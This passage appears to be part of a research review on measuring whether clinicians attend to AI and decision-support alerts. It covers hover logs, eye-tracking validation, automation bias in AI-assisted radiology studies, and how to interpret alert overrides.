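One way to handle the uncertainty is to treat a hover as an imperfect test for looking, much as a swab is an imperfect test for an infection. The test's sensitivity is the share of looked-at alerts that receive a hover. Its specificity is the share of alerts nobody looked at that receive no hover. The observed hover rate then combines correct hovers and false ones:

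observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The true rate is the share of alerts that the clinician looked at. Collecting the terms that contain it gives:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The median radiologist in the embolism study had a hover rate of 32%. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.95. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. Then:

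(0.32 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 49%

Under these assumptions, the radiologist looked at about half of the alerts, although the log shows hovers on less than a third. With 1,000 alerts, the numbers would be:

| | Hover logged | No hover logged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at | 295 | 196 | 491 |
| Not looked at | 25 | 484 | 509 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

In this example, a hover is good evidence that the radiologist looked at the alert, because they looked at 295 of the 320 alerts with a hover (92%). A missing hover is much weaker evidence that they didn't look, because they also looked at 196 of the 680 alerts without one (29%).

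The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows for the same hover rate of 32%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Implied share of alerts looked at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 53% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 7% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 108% (impossible) |

The same log could therefore come from a radiologist who looks at most alerts or from one who looks at hardly any. The impossible result in the last row rules out that combination of sensitivity and specificity. The observed hover rate is a weighted average of the rate for looked-at alerts and the rate for the others, so it must lie between the two. If looking makes a hover more likely, a hover rate of 32% requires a sensitivity of at least 0.32 and a specificity of at least 0.68, which still leaves a wide range of possible values.

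The correction also magnifies chance variation. If hovering has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95 for looking, then for the radiologist who hovered over 10 of 31 alerts, the interval widens from 19% to 50% for the share hovered over to 25% to 82% for the share looked at. The real uncertainty is larger, because a study would also have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity.

### When clinicians use the mouse differently

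A single correction for everyone assumes that all clinicians hover equally often when they look. The individual differences in the web-search study make this doubtful. Suppose two radiologists each look at 60% of their alerts and specificity is 0.95 for both. The first uses the mouse a lot and has a sensitivity of 0.80. The second prefers keyboard shortcuts and has a sensitivity of 0.30. Their hover rates are:

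0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 50%

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 20%

In the embolism study, the first radiologist would probably fall into the highest hover group and the second into one of the lower ones, although they are equally attentive. Applying the shared sensitivity of 0.60 makes the error worse, giving 82% for the first radiologist and 27% for the second.

Hover rates can even rank radiologists in the wrong order. If the keyboard user looked at 90% of alerts and the mouse user at only 40%, their hover rates would be about 28% and 35%, so the less attentive radiologist would appear more engaged. Applying the same correction to both can't fix this, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

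Specificity can vary as well, partly because a longer reading gives the cursor more time to wander onto the alert. Suppose this happens at random, once an hour on average. The chance of at least one accidental hover while the alert is on screen for t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/60)

That is about 3% for an alert on screen for 2 minutes and 19% for one on screen for 13 minutes. A radiologist who reads slowly or receives harder scans would have more false hovers, so comparisons between radiologists should account for how long each alert was visible.

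### Designing a validation study

To measure sensitivity and specificity, researchers would have to record eye movements during a sample of real reading sessions and compare them with the vendor's log. Eye-tracking equipment can be used in radiology. *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation using mobile eye-tracking glasses* recorded radiologists' eye movements while they read scans and dictated. The researchers recalibrated the glasses between cases when necessary and discarded one of 19 radiologists' recordings from one experiment because of poor calibration. A team including Ilica and Aras connected an eye tracker to an open-source image viewer and tracked the reader's attention as they scrolled back and forth.

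Before looking at any data, the researchers should define the alert region and what counts as a look. The region needs a margin because those glasses were accurate to about half a degree, which is roughly 5 millimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) added 50 pixels around each lesion in their study of AI marks on chest X-rays, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*. A wider margin counts more near misses as looks, so repeating the analysis with several margins would help. If the alert window can move, the log also has to record its position.

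Researchers could define a look at the orange alert as any fixation on it, or as at least half a second of gaze on the preview. Both definitions would miss a radiologist who saw the color in peripheral vision, because an eye tracker records only where the eyes point. Researchers could check for this by asking radiologists, shortly after some of the scans, what color the alert had been.

Missing gaze data can also make a genuine hover look false. Matsumoto and colleagues accepted a reading if the tracker captured more than half of the gaze samples. That may be enough for a radiologist who spends a long time on a lesion, but a glance at an alert could easily fall into a gap and be recorded as "not looked at." Researchers studying alerts should mark these cases as unknown and report how many there were.

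A hover can also match a look by coincidence, as when a radiologist studies the preview in the second minute and passes the cursor over the alert in the ninth. A second analysis could count a hover as a match only if the radiologist's eyes were on the alert during the hover or within about a second before it, since the cursor lags behind the eyes. Comparing the two analyses would show how much of the agreement is coincidence.

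The hardest part may be collecting enough alerts. Estimating one radiologist's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, when the true value is about 0.60, takes about 92 alerts that the radiologist looked at. If they look at half of their alerts, the test needs roughly 190 alerts. Radiologists in the embolism study read an average of 10.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, so each radiologist would get about one alert a month on average. At that rate, the recording would take around 14 years.

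To collect enough alerts from each radiologist, a study would have to choose busy radiologists, include alerts for other conditions, or add sessions with old scans. Even with 30 alerts each, the individual results would be imprecise. If a radiologist looked at 15 alerts and hovered over 9 of them, the estimated sensitivity of hovering as a sign of looking would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 80%. Combining results from 20 such radiologists in a multilevel model could still show whether sensitivity varies a lot between people.

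Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity for each clinician, because overall agreement can be misleading. If a radiologist looks at 5% of alerts and never hovers, the hover log matches the eye tracker on 95% of alerts even though it records none of the looks. Comparing each radiologist's hover rate during the study with their usual rate would also help, since people who know a camera is following their eyes may behave differently.

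Each version of the interface also needs its own results. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription Behavior*, a randomized crossover trial, tested two layouts of software for ordering drugs. Doctors looked at the alerts for an average of 120 seconds per scenario in one layout and 71 seconds in the other, which grouped the alerts in a table. If a new layout can change viewing time that much, it could also change how often doctors hover over an alert when they look at it. A vendor that moves or enlarges its alert would therefore need to repeat the eye tracking, at least on a small scale, before anyone compared hover rates from the old and new versions.

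## Testing whether attention leads to correct decisions

Even if eye tracking confirmed that every hover was a genuine look, hospitals would not know whether looking helped. Radiologists sometimes look at a tumor for several seconds and then report the scan as normal. Eye-tracking studies of AI-assisted reading suggest that an AI can greatly change what radiologists decide while barely changing how they look at the image.

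### Three ways to miss a finding

Researchers usually sort missed findings into three types, following Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who studied how radiologists search chest X-rays. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, they look at it but notice nothing unusual. In a decision error, they notice it and wrongly judge it harmless. An AI mark could prevent a search error by showing the radiologist where to look, but it may not help someone who has already examined the spot and rejected it.

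Researchers infer the type of error from gaze dwell time because an eye tracker can't record what someone noticed. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, counts a missed cancer as a search error if the radiologist's eyes never stopped in the region around it. If they stopped there for one second or less, the miss is a recognition error, and if they stayed longer, it is a decision error.

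Most misses on chest X-rays may be decision errors by this rule. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, tracked the eyes of four radiologists as they looked for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. The radiologists looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, so none of the misses were search errors. About 65% came after more than a second of gaze and count as decision errors, and the other 35% count as recognition errors. In the full group of seven radiologists, the missed nodules were not significantly harder to see than the others, on a measure combining size, contrast and sharpness of outline.

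Search errors are more common on CT, where the lungs are spread over hundreds of slices. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a study in which radiologists looked for 157 nodules on CT scans. One radiologist looked at only 100 of them and reported 47, missing 53 that they had looked at and 57 that they hadn't. An AI preview that opens the right slice could help with the 57 they never looked at, which is one reason to expect more from previews on CT than from marks on an X-ray.

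### Why gaze time separates these errors only in part

The one-second rule is approximate. In Manning and colleagues' data, radiologists made about a fifth of their decisions that a nodule was present after looking at the area for a second or less, so recognition can be quick. They also looked for more than a second at about a fifth of the areas they correctly judged to be clear. A long look at a missed nodule may therefore mean that the radiologist considered and rejected it, or only that the anatomy there was complicated.

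Search errors seem easier to identify, but what counts as one depends on the margin that researchers allow around the tumor. Gommers used a margin of 3 degrees, or about 3 centimeters on a screen 60 centimeters away. A radiologist whose eyes stopped 2.5 centimeters from the tumor would therefore count as having looked at it. One who noticed a large tumor only in peripheral vision and dismissed it would count as having made a search error.

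The way researchers add up gaze time also affects how they classify a miss. A mammogram (a breast X-ray) usually shows each breast from two angles, and Gommers classified each miss by the region with the longest gaze. By this method, a radiologist who missed a tumor after looking at it for 0.8 seconds in each view, or 1.6 seconds in total, would have made a recognition error. Five separate quarter-second glances in one view add up to 1.25 seconds, which would make the miss a decision error even if the radiologist never paused long enough to think about the tumor.

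### A large loss of accuracy with a small change in gaze

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with an AI from the company Lunit, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The readers saw every mark that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included 14 mammograms on which the AI had missed the cancer and another 14 on which it had marked something but there was no cancer.

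On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers that a reader detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In other words, the typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI. Yet the readers' fixations on these mammograms fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Over a reading of 25 seconds, that is:

0.47 × 25 ≈ 11.8 fixations

0.44 × 25 = 11.0 fixations

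The typical reader missed almost half the cancers they had found before, yet the number of fixations differed by less than one. A hospital that monitored only how actively its readers looked at the images would have had little warning of the decline.

The average fixation also fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts differ on which mammograms this applied to. Taib and colleagues' abstract reports it for the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers. The abstract is probably right, because Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers interpreting the shorter fixations as a "more superficial review" of false marks.

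The fixation rate counts pauses anywhere on the image, so it can't show whether readers looked at the cancers. A reader who moved three fixations from a tumor to an AI mark on harmless tissue would have the same rate as before. So would a reader who examined the tumor for as long as before but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. The first reader made a search error and the second a decision error, which may need different remedies.

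The rate is also surprisingly low. People examining a picture usually make two or three fixations per second. The software may have counted only long pauses, or only pauses in certain areas. If so, the readers' brief looks at the tumors could have changed a lot without affecting the result.

### How far to trust the 32-point drop

With only 14 cancers in this group, each one changes a reader's sensitivity by 7 percentage points. A bigger concern is that everyone read without AI first, so some of the change may come from the second session rather than from the AI. If readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They did raise fewer false alarms on the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, where median specificity (the share of women without cancer whom a reader did not recall) rose from 21% to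 39%. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help show whether this happened, because a general reluctance to recall women would have lowered it too.

Specificity may also have risen because readers trusted the AI's low scores. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked this mammogram as suspicious on their own, but only two did with the AI. The study counts these marks as false alarms, but a reader may well take a score of 10 out of 100 as reassurance. If so, the readers were following the AI on both kinds of mammogram, which helped them on one kind and hurt them on the other.

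The test set also made the AI look much worse than it would in ordinary screening. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. Hall adds that the readers had limited experience with AI. Readers who used such an error-prone tool every day might learn to distrust it, and the drop would shrink. If the tool were nearly always right, they might trust it more and check less, so the effect on each cancer the AI missed could be even larger.

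### A narrower search with better results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found a more favorable effect in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which is also a chapter of Gommers's dissertation. Twelve Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first alone and then with the AI system Transpara. The AI displayed a risk category as soon as a radiologist opened the case. The radiologist had to click a button to see where the suspicious regions were.

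The radiologists' accuracy, measured as the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. The AUC is the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen mammogram without cancer. The radiologists would therefore have put about 7 in 100 such pairs in the wrong order without AI and 3 in 100 with it. For their yes-or-no recall decisions, sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

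The radiologists looked at the cancers for longer with the AI (5.4 seconds, versus 4.4 without it), and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, versus 11.1%). Gommers and colleagues reasonably describe this as a more efficient search. But the AI's marks and scores appeared right beside the tumors, so the radiologists may have spent some of the extra second reading a score.

The smaller coverage isn't necessarily dangerous. Even without AI, the radiologists' fixations covered only about a ninth of the breast, and they still recalled 82% of the cancers. They presumably ruled out much of the rest with peripheral vision. The risk comes when the AI draws attention away from a cancer the radiologist would otherwise have examined. In one example from the dissertation, the AI rated a cancer as only intermediate risk. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled the woman without AI,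 but only four did with it.

That cancer may be an exception. The AI rated 59 of the 75 cancers as very high risk, and radiologists recalled these in 89.5% of readings without AI and 95.6% with it. Subtracting them from the totals gives the results for the other 16 cancers, each read by 12 radiologists:

without AI: (735 − 634) ÷ 192 ≈ 53%

with AI: (785 − 677) ÷ 192 ≈ 56%

On average, radiologists did not get worse at finding the cancers that the AI was less sure about. In contrast, Taib and colleagues' study found a 32-point drop for cancers the AI did not mark, perhaps because even an intermediate score gives radiologists some reason to look.

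### When copying the AI would score best

Most AI errors in Gommers and colleagues' study were mild, since the AI's own AUC was 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help. The readers could have had more faith in the AI, as Jeremy Wolfe, a vision scientist at Harvard, wrote in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

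In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) asked eight trainees and medical students to fill in a report template for 35 chest X-rays, once with a blank template and once with the AI's suggestions already filled in. The prefilled template cut the average time per X-ray from 37 to 25 seconds. Agreement with a panel of experts rose from 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Eye movements did not differ significantly, though readers tended to look around the image less when they had the AI's suggestions.

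The AI's own agreement with the experts was 0.81, compared with an average of 0.71 for the readers. A reader who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-ray would therefore have beaten the group's average. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the suggestions. The readers probably did, but the gap also means that their changes made the reports worse on average.

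If the AI is nearly always right, a reader's accuracy does not show whether they checked its output. Someone who copies the output will be wrong only when the AI is, so their score will hardly drop on a test with very few AI mistakes.

### A wider search, and the problem of session order

AI marks can widen a radiologist's search. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, Matsumoto and colleagues showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes that simulated an AI's output. They told the radiologists that the AI had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and placed the boxes to match. On the 96 X-rays with a correctly marked nodule, the radiologists' gaze reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The radiologists also took 4.9 seconds longer overall, and their gaze crossed 10.5 percentage points more of the lung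 area. All three found more of these nodules with the boxes.

Twelve other X-rays had a nodule but no box. Two of the radiologists did slightly better on these in the session with boxes, one finding eight nodules instead of seven and the other seven instead of five. The third found only two in the session with boxes, compared with eight in the session without them, yet seems to have looked at these X-rays more thoroughly when the boxes were switched on. This radiologist's median reading time was 11.7 seconds with boxes and 5.0 without, and their gaze crossed 62% of the lung area compared with 41%.

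If those figures are right, the radiologist searched longer and more widely with the boxes but still missed six nodules that they found in the session without them. That would fit a decision error, in which the radiologist notices something but dismisses it because there is no box. But the figures cover only eight X-rays with usable eye tracking, and the appendix they come from appears to reverse the labels of the two sessions, judging by the numbers it repeats from the main table. If the labels are correct for these X-rays, the radiologist searched less and missed more nodules.

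Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of AI marks on visual search may vary with the type of image and the task. The order of the sessions is another possible reason for the conflicting results.

| Study | Session with AI | Change in looking with AI | Change in accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | Second | Fixations per second fell from 0.47 to 0.44 | Sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% |
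| Gommers and colleagues, all mammograms | Second | Breast area covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, correctly marked nodules | First | Lung area covered rose by 10.5 points | All three readers found more nodules |

In all three studies, radiologists looked around less in the second session, whether or not that was the session with AI. They may have become familiar with the software or remembered some of the images. These effects can't explain everything, since the radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study looked longer at the cancers in their second session. But a study in which half of the radiologists start with AI and half start without it would give much better evidence on whether AI narrows the search.

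### How AI can find more cancers and still cause misses

A week after Taib and colleagues' paper, the same journal published an apparently opposite result. Matthew McCabe, a data scientist at the AI company DeepHealth, and colleagues studied the company's software in ordinary use. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, a company announcement (Axente, 2026), reports that the study covered 577,000 mammograms, 95 radiologists and 109 American sites. For every 1,000 examinations, general radiologists found 4.99 cancers with the software, compared with 3.76 before.

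Pesapane's opinion piece on AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues that the human reader reconciles the two studies. A simpler explanation is that the studies counted different cancers. Taib and colleagues' drop concerns only cancers that the AI missed, while McCabe and colleagues counted all detected cancers, so the same radiologists could produce both results.

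Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. Without the AI, radiologists find 70% of each group, or 63 and 7. With it, they find 80% of the marked cancers and 40% of the others:

without AI: 63 + 7 = 70 cancers

with AI: 72 + 4 = 76 cancers

The total rises by six even though the radiologists now find only four of the ten cancers that the AI missed. The AI still helps overall, but three women whose cancers radiologists would have found without it receive a normal result.

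McCabe and colleagues' study can't show whether this happened. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers had no data on missed cancers or on those that appeared between screenings. The program also added a second review by a breast specialist when the AI found an examination suspicious but the first radiologist had cleared it, so some of the extra cancers may come from the specialist's review rather than from better reading by the first radiologist. Cancers that the AI misses don't trigger this second review.

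### Longer dwell times without better answers

Baysari and colleagues tested more directly whether attention to alerts in health records is linked to correct decisions. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 drug orders in hospital prescribing software, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. All the students then entered the same 20 orders, with the same 10 alerts. They had to override an alert if it did not apply to the patient and cancel the order if the alert was for a real error. The students thought they were testing how easy the software was to use, and the researchers had told them to work quickly.

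| Alerts seen beforehand | Median dwell time | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 30 | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 48 | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen few alerts kept them open about five seconds longer than those who had seen many, but were no more accurate. Across all responses, dwell time did not predict whether a student answered correctly (p = 0.9).

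Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students who saw many alerts learned that they didn't need to spend time on them. As with the blood-pressure alert at Duke, the fall in dwell time could also have come from practice in finding the right button. Almost all of the fall came between 6 and 30 alerts.

The lack of a link between dwell time and accuracy also has several possible explanations. The test was fairly easy, with about 88% of responses correct, so attention had little room to improve accuracy. A standard analysis of this kind looks for accuracy that steadily rises or falls with dwell time, so it could miss a pattern in which students made mistakes both when they clicked without reading and when they stared at an alert they didn't understand. The information that decided whether an alert applied, such as the patient's allergies, was on the order screen and the task sheet, so a student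 who had already read it could respond correctly at once.

The required response mattered much more than the time. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.5 times higher when the correct response was to override the alert than when it was to cancel the order. Given the overall accuracy, that means students were right roughly 95% of the time when they should have overridden and 81% when they should have cancelled. Overriding let students complete the list of orders they had been given, so they had a reason to prefer it, and some of their correct overrides may have involved no judgment about the patient.

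### What novices can show

Baysari and colleagues chose students because they had no history with medication alerts, so the researchers could control how many each student had seen. Hospital doctors have already seen differing numbers of alerts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of recent alerts from years of habit. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that exposure to alerts can shorten dwell times, at least within one session.

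The study gives much weaker evidence on how often clinicians would respond correctly. The students had limited clinical knowledge, so reading an alert carefully may have helped them less than it would help a doctor. No patient could be harmed, and nobody told the students whether their responses were right. The lack of feedback is perhaps the most realistic part, since hospital doctors rarely learn what happened after they overrode an alert.

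Research on AI suggests that novices are also easier to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 in both conditions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI output lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and by 4.8 among all participants. An experiment that uses only students could therefore overstate the effect on experienced staff.

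Experience offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82% to 46%. The experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped well with false marks but badly with missing ones. Experience may help people reject a false mark because they can inspect the spot and recognize a harmless structure, whereas a missing mark gives them nothing to inspect. The studies are too small to establish this, but it would be worth testing.

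### Relying on a silent AI

The worst results in these studies came when the AI did not mark something it should have, and alert logs are least useful for these cases. If the AI raises no alert, the radiologist has nothing to hover over, open or dismiss, and the scan is left out of the denominator of the hover rate.

Suppose two radiologists each hover over 30% of their alerts, and the AI misses 20 clots on each radiologist's scans. The first radiologist searches every scan independently and finds 14 of the 20. The second reads more quickly when there is no alert and finds 8. Their identical hover rates don't show that the second radiologist left six more patients with clots undiagnosed.

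Comparing the AI's output with the signed reports reveals a clot that the AI missed only if the radiologist diagnosed it. If both missed it, the record looks the same as one for a patient without a clot. The more a radiologist relies on the AI when it finds nothing, the fewer disagreements the comparison will show.

A clinician can read a grey indicator or a "low risk" label without touching the mouse. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, an effect that the log of clicks on the marks would not record.

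Reading time might reveal some of this reliance. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average time two readers spent on a mammogram from 21 to 13 seconds. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. But faster reading is one of the main benefits hospitals want from AI, and it does no harm when the scan is normal. A hospital could use a drop in reading time on cleared scans to decide where to look for missed findings, but not to determine whether there are any.

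A more informative measure is the share of AI-cleared scans on which radiologists find a clot. This share should fall if radiologists start relying on the AI, but it would also fall if the vendor improved the AI so that it missed fewer clots. To separate the two, the hospital could hide the AI's negative result on a random half of the cleared scans until the radiologist has drafted a report. If radiologists find clots on 1.8% of the scans where the result is hidden and 1.2% where it is visible, seeing the result is probably making them miss clots. Some of the extra diagnoses could be false alarms, so experts who haven't seen the AI's output would have to check them.

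Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI output. Software that enforced this order and saved each draft could also capture some of the AI's influence when the AI finds nothing. For example, a radiologist might delete "possible embolism" just after a grey indicator appears. The hospital would have to log when each negative result appeared on screen, as well as each alert.

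## Interpreting dismissals, overrides and agreement

Closing an alert or signing a report that contradicts the AI is a definite act, unlike a missing hover, but the log doesn't show whether the clinician considered the warning and rejected it or never read it. Distinguishing the two requires records from outside the alert log, and even a carefully reasoned rejection can be wrong.

### Five reasons for one click

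Suppose a pop-up recommends a blood-pressure drug for a patient with kidney disease, and the doctor closes it. The table lists five possible explanations and the records that would help identify each.

| Meaning | Example | Most useful extra record |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned rejection | The drug once made the patient's throat swell | Chart review, to find the earlier reaction |
| Habit | The doctor closes every such box unread | An interview, or a run of very fast dismissals |
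| Postponement | The doctor wants to measure the blood pressure again | Later measurements and orders |
| Problem already handled | A colleague has just changed the treatment | Orders placed before the alert |
| Wrong recipient | A kidney specialist manages this patient's blood pressure | The doctor's stated reason, checked against the care team |

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert they had tested in a randomized trial at 15 primary care clinics. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it before continuing. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%.

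Most of the overrides came with a plan, so the alert may not have been the failure those figures suggest. In 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors said they would repeat the blood-pressure measurement (283 times), review the chart (188) or discuss the drug with the patient (179). The typed comments included "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling caused by the recommended type of drug), "already discussed" and "Not PCP" (the recipient wasn't the patient's primary care physician).

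Samal and colleagues think these reasons show that doctors read and understood the recommendation. Many probably did, but a doctor who wanted to get into the chart had to choose a reason, and any on the list would do. One comment was just "x". The researchers could test the most common reason by checking how often a new blood-pressure reading followed it.

Later orders suggest that the alert had an effect. Doctors placed and signed orders matching the recommendation for 49.9% of patients in the group with the alert and 34.6% in the group without it. Some doctors who closed the alert probably followed its advice later, through the ordinary ordering screen.

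Accepting an alert is ambiguous too. Doctors signed only about a third of the blood tests they had placed from the alert. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake. In one of these cases, the patient found a blood-pressure drug they had never taken on their medication list.

Interviews can reveal reasons that a preset list leaves out. One clinician asked Khan and Schnipper why doctors, rather than nurses, had to order antiseptic wipes for patients with a central line (a tube into a large vein). A doctor who closes the alert for that reason isn't rejecting infection control. Another clinician described writing a note to the pharmacy to explain an order, but the alert still appeared. Interviews are a poor way to count such cases, though. Only four of Khan and Schnipper's 15 interviewees were recruited through an email to about 444 clinicians, and colleagues suggested the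 other 11.

### How often clinicians are right to override

Researchers have to check an override against the patient's condition to judge whether it was right. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government's patient-safety website, describes how Nanji and colleagues did this for drug alerts over three years at a large teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of overrides were appropriate across all the types of alert studied, but the share varied widely.

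| What the alert warned about or recommended | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| A duplicate drug | 98% |
| A recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| A substitute from the hospital's approved drug list | 82.5% |
| A different drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| A different drug because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

At these rates, a doctor who overrides 100 duplicate-drug alerts makes about two mistakes, while one who overrides 100 kidney alerts makes about 98. If a hospital ranked its doctors by override rate, the ranking would mostly reflect which alerts they happened to receive.

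Even the figure for one type of alert may not apply elsewhere. AHRQ PSNet's *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* summarizes a later study of kidney alerts by Shah and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. EHRIntelligence reports that doctors there overrode all 37,100 alerts recommending a different dose and all 5,095 advising against a drug. Yet 90.5% of the dose overrides and 76.5% of the others were appropriate. The hospital had replaced its own software, whose kidney alerts were carefully tailored, with a commercial system, which may explain much of the contrast with Nanji and colleagues' 2.2%.

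A doctor can be right to override an appropriate alert. Shah and colleagues judged 12.5% of the dose alerts appropriate and 9.5% of the overrides inappropriate. If both figures cover the same alerts, doctors had good reason to override at least 3% of them even though the alerts were appropriate, perhaps because the patient's kidneys were already recovering.

Clinicians who frequently override alerts are not necessarily careless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a review of eight overrides from each of the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts. The reviewers judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest still matter, because some involved drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

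Clinicians also go along with alerts that they should ignore. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 drug alerts were clinically relevant. Physicians had not overridden 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts in the whole system was probably higher.

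Chart review is also limited, because it judges the decision and not the attention behind it. In Nanji and colleagues' study, a doctor who closed every duplicate-drug alert unread would have been right 98% of the time. A doctor who reads a kidney alert carefully but misjudges the dose would count as wrong. To study whether doctors check alerts, researchers need cases in which the careless response is wrong.

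Few researchers even report whether overrides were appropriate. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported override rates and three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. In its discussion, the one review that defined alert fatigue proposed combining the rate of inappropriate overrides with a measure of mental workload or desensitization.

Ray and colleagues suggest that comparing alert types could help identify fatigue. If clinicians are simply tired of alerts, they should override all types at similarly high rates. If the rates differ, clinicians may be judging some alerts less relevant, rightly or wrongly. This check is useful, but rates could also differ because fatigue sets in faster for the types that appear most often. Ray and colleagues also propose identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses, which handles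 this problem better because it compares clinicians with their own earlier behavior. But this method requires repeated chart review, and nobody has yet validated it.

### What doctors do after opening an alert

A record of what a doctor did after an alert is usually stronger evidence of engagement than a record that the doctor opened it. Doctors may open an alert only to clear it from the inbox. If the alert recommends a lower dose and the doctor lowers the dose, the doctor has at least reached the same conclusion.

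*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked messages to primary care doctors about patients who had just left the hospital. Doctors went straight from the message to the patient's record in 33.8% of 616 cases. The table shows how this varied with message content. The last two columns cover a larger set of 799 messages, including some that a colleague opened, and count the doctor's actions by the end of the next day.

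| Type of message | Opened the record at once | Viewed or ordered medication | Viewed or ordered laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 28.1% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| Recommended a test | 47.1% | 24.3% | 35.5% |
| Recommended a medication change | 54.8% | 48.6% | 54.1% |

Doctors seem to have responded to the content, because they did more when the message contained a specific request. But the 54.8% is only 17 of 31 messages, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. A doctor who did nothing after an information-only message may also have responded correctly, since it contained no request.

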